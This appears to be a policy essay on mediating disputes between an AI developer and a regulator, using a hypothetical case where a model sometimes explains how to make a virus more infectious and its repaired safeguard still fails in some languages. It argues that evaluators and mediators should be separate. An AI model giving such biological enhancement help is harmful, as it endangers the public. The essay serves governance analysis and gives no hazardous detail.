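In a hypothetical case, AISI finds that a new model sometimes explains how to make a virus more infectious. A regulator has the power to seek a 12-week suspension of the model. The developer offers to wait one week, but the regulator demands all 12.

Each week of delay costs the developer $10 million. It thinks a court has a 50% chance of upholding the 12-week suspension, and that going to court would cost $10 million. Refusing to settle would therefore cost it 0.5 × $120 million + $10 million, or $70 million on average, as much as a seven-week delay. The regulator expects to get a six-week delay on average by going to court, but would accept four weeks to avoid the risk of a humiliating defeat. Both would therefore prefer any delay between four and seven weeks to going to court.

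Neither side knows this, and neither will tell the mediator its true limit. The developer says it cannot wait more than two weeks, and the regulator says it needs at least ten. Kydd points out that a party with a reason to bluff its opponent has the same reason to bluff a mediator who will pass the message on.

The mediator learns more by asking what each side is worried about. The developer fears that the delay will have no end, and it has promised the model to a group of business customers who have no use for biology. The regulator is worried only about the biology. The mediator therefore drafts a package:

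- the business customers get the model on time, with biology questions blocked
- everyone else waits five weeks while the developer repairs the safeguard
- AISI repeats its test in the fifth week, against a standard fixed now
- if the model passes, the regulator has no further objection to its release

If sales to the business customers bring in $4 million a week, the five weeks cost the developer $30 million instead of $50 million. The mediator gives both sides the same text and asks each for a private yes or no. It announces the answers only if both say yes, so a side that accepts does not weaken its position if the other refuses. If the two sides hesitate, AISI could offer extra testers so that the retest happens a week earlier, which would save the developer another $6 million.

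If the regulator could not seek a suspension, it would probably get little more than the week the developer first offered, however well the package was drafted. Britain is roughly in this position today, so AISI would have little to mediate.

### Keeping confidences while inspecting

During those talks, one of the developer's engineers might admit that the repaired safeguard still fails in some languages. A mediator could respond by proposing a longer delay for those languages, but an inspector would have to test for the failure and report it. If the same body does both jobs, the developer will tell the engineer not to mention the failure.

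In the US, the Uniform Mediation Act, a model law that about a dozen states have adopted, generally bars mediators from sending a report or assessment of a dispute to a court or agency that may rule on it. They may say only whether the parties met and whether they settled. If AISI's evidence went to a new British regulator, as MPs have proposed, AISI could not follow such a rule while mediating the same dispute. The EU's AI Office is even less like a mediator, because it would be negotiating on behalf of the authority that can fine the developer.

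The International Committee of the Red Cross shows that one organisation can sometimes both inspect and mediate. It visits prisoners of war and normally reports its findings only to the authorities holding them. It protects this confidentiality, and in 1999 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled that one of its former interpreters could not be made to testify. Zartman and Touval trace part of its influence to its ability to give or withhold approval of a government's conduct. But they add that its limited leverage is enough because governments see the humanitarian questions as secondary, which is probably not how a developer would see its launch date.

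An evaluation body that copied the Red Cross would also have to keep most of its findings private. It would then lose publication, one of the few means of influence it controls. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack was valuable because the public could read it.

Combining the roles has advantages. An evaluator already knows the model, so it can spot an unworkable proposal at once and later check whether the developer has done what it promised. An outside mediator would first have to learn the subject, and there may not be time for that a week before a launch. But an evaluator that has helped build a compromise has a stake in it, and may be reluctant to report a poor retest result that would end the deal. Putting the mediators and testers in separate teams would help a little, but the developer would know that both still answer to the same director.

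In disputes between a developer and a regulator, it is better for the evaluation body not to be the mediator. The evaluation body would give both sides the same technical findings and check compliance later, while a separate mediator would hear confidences and draft the terms. The mediator's promise of secrecy would need exceptions, agreed before the talks, for immediate danger to life and for incidents that the law requires a developer to report. Governments could also choose a few mediators in advance and give them security clearance, so that urgent disputes don't wait for background checks.
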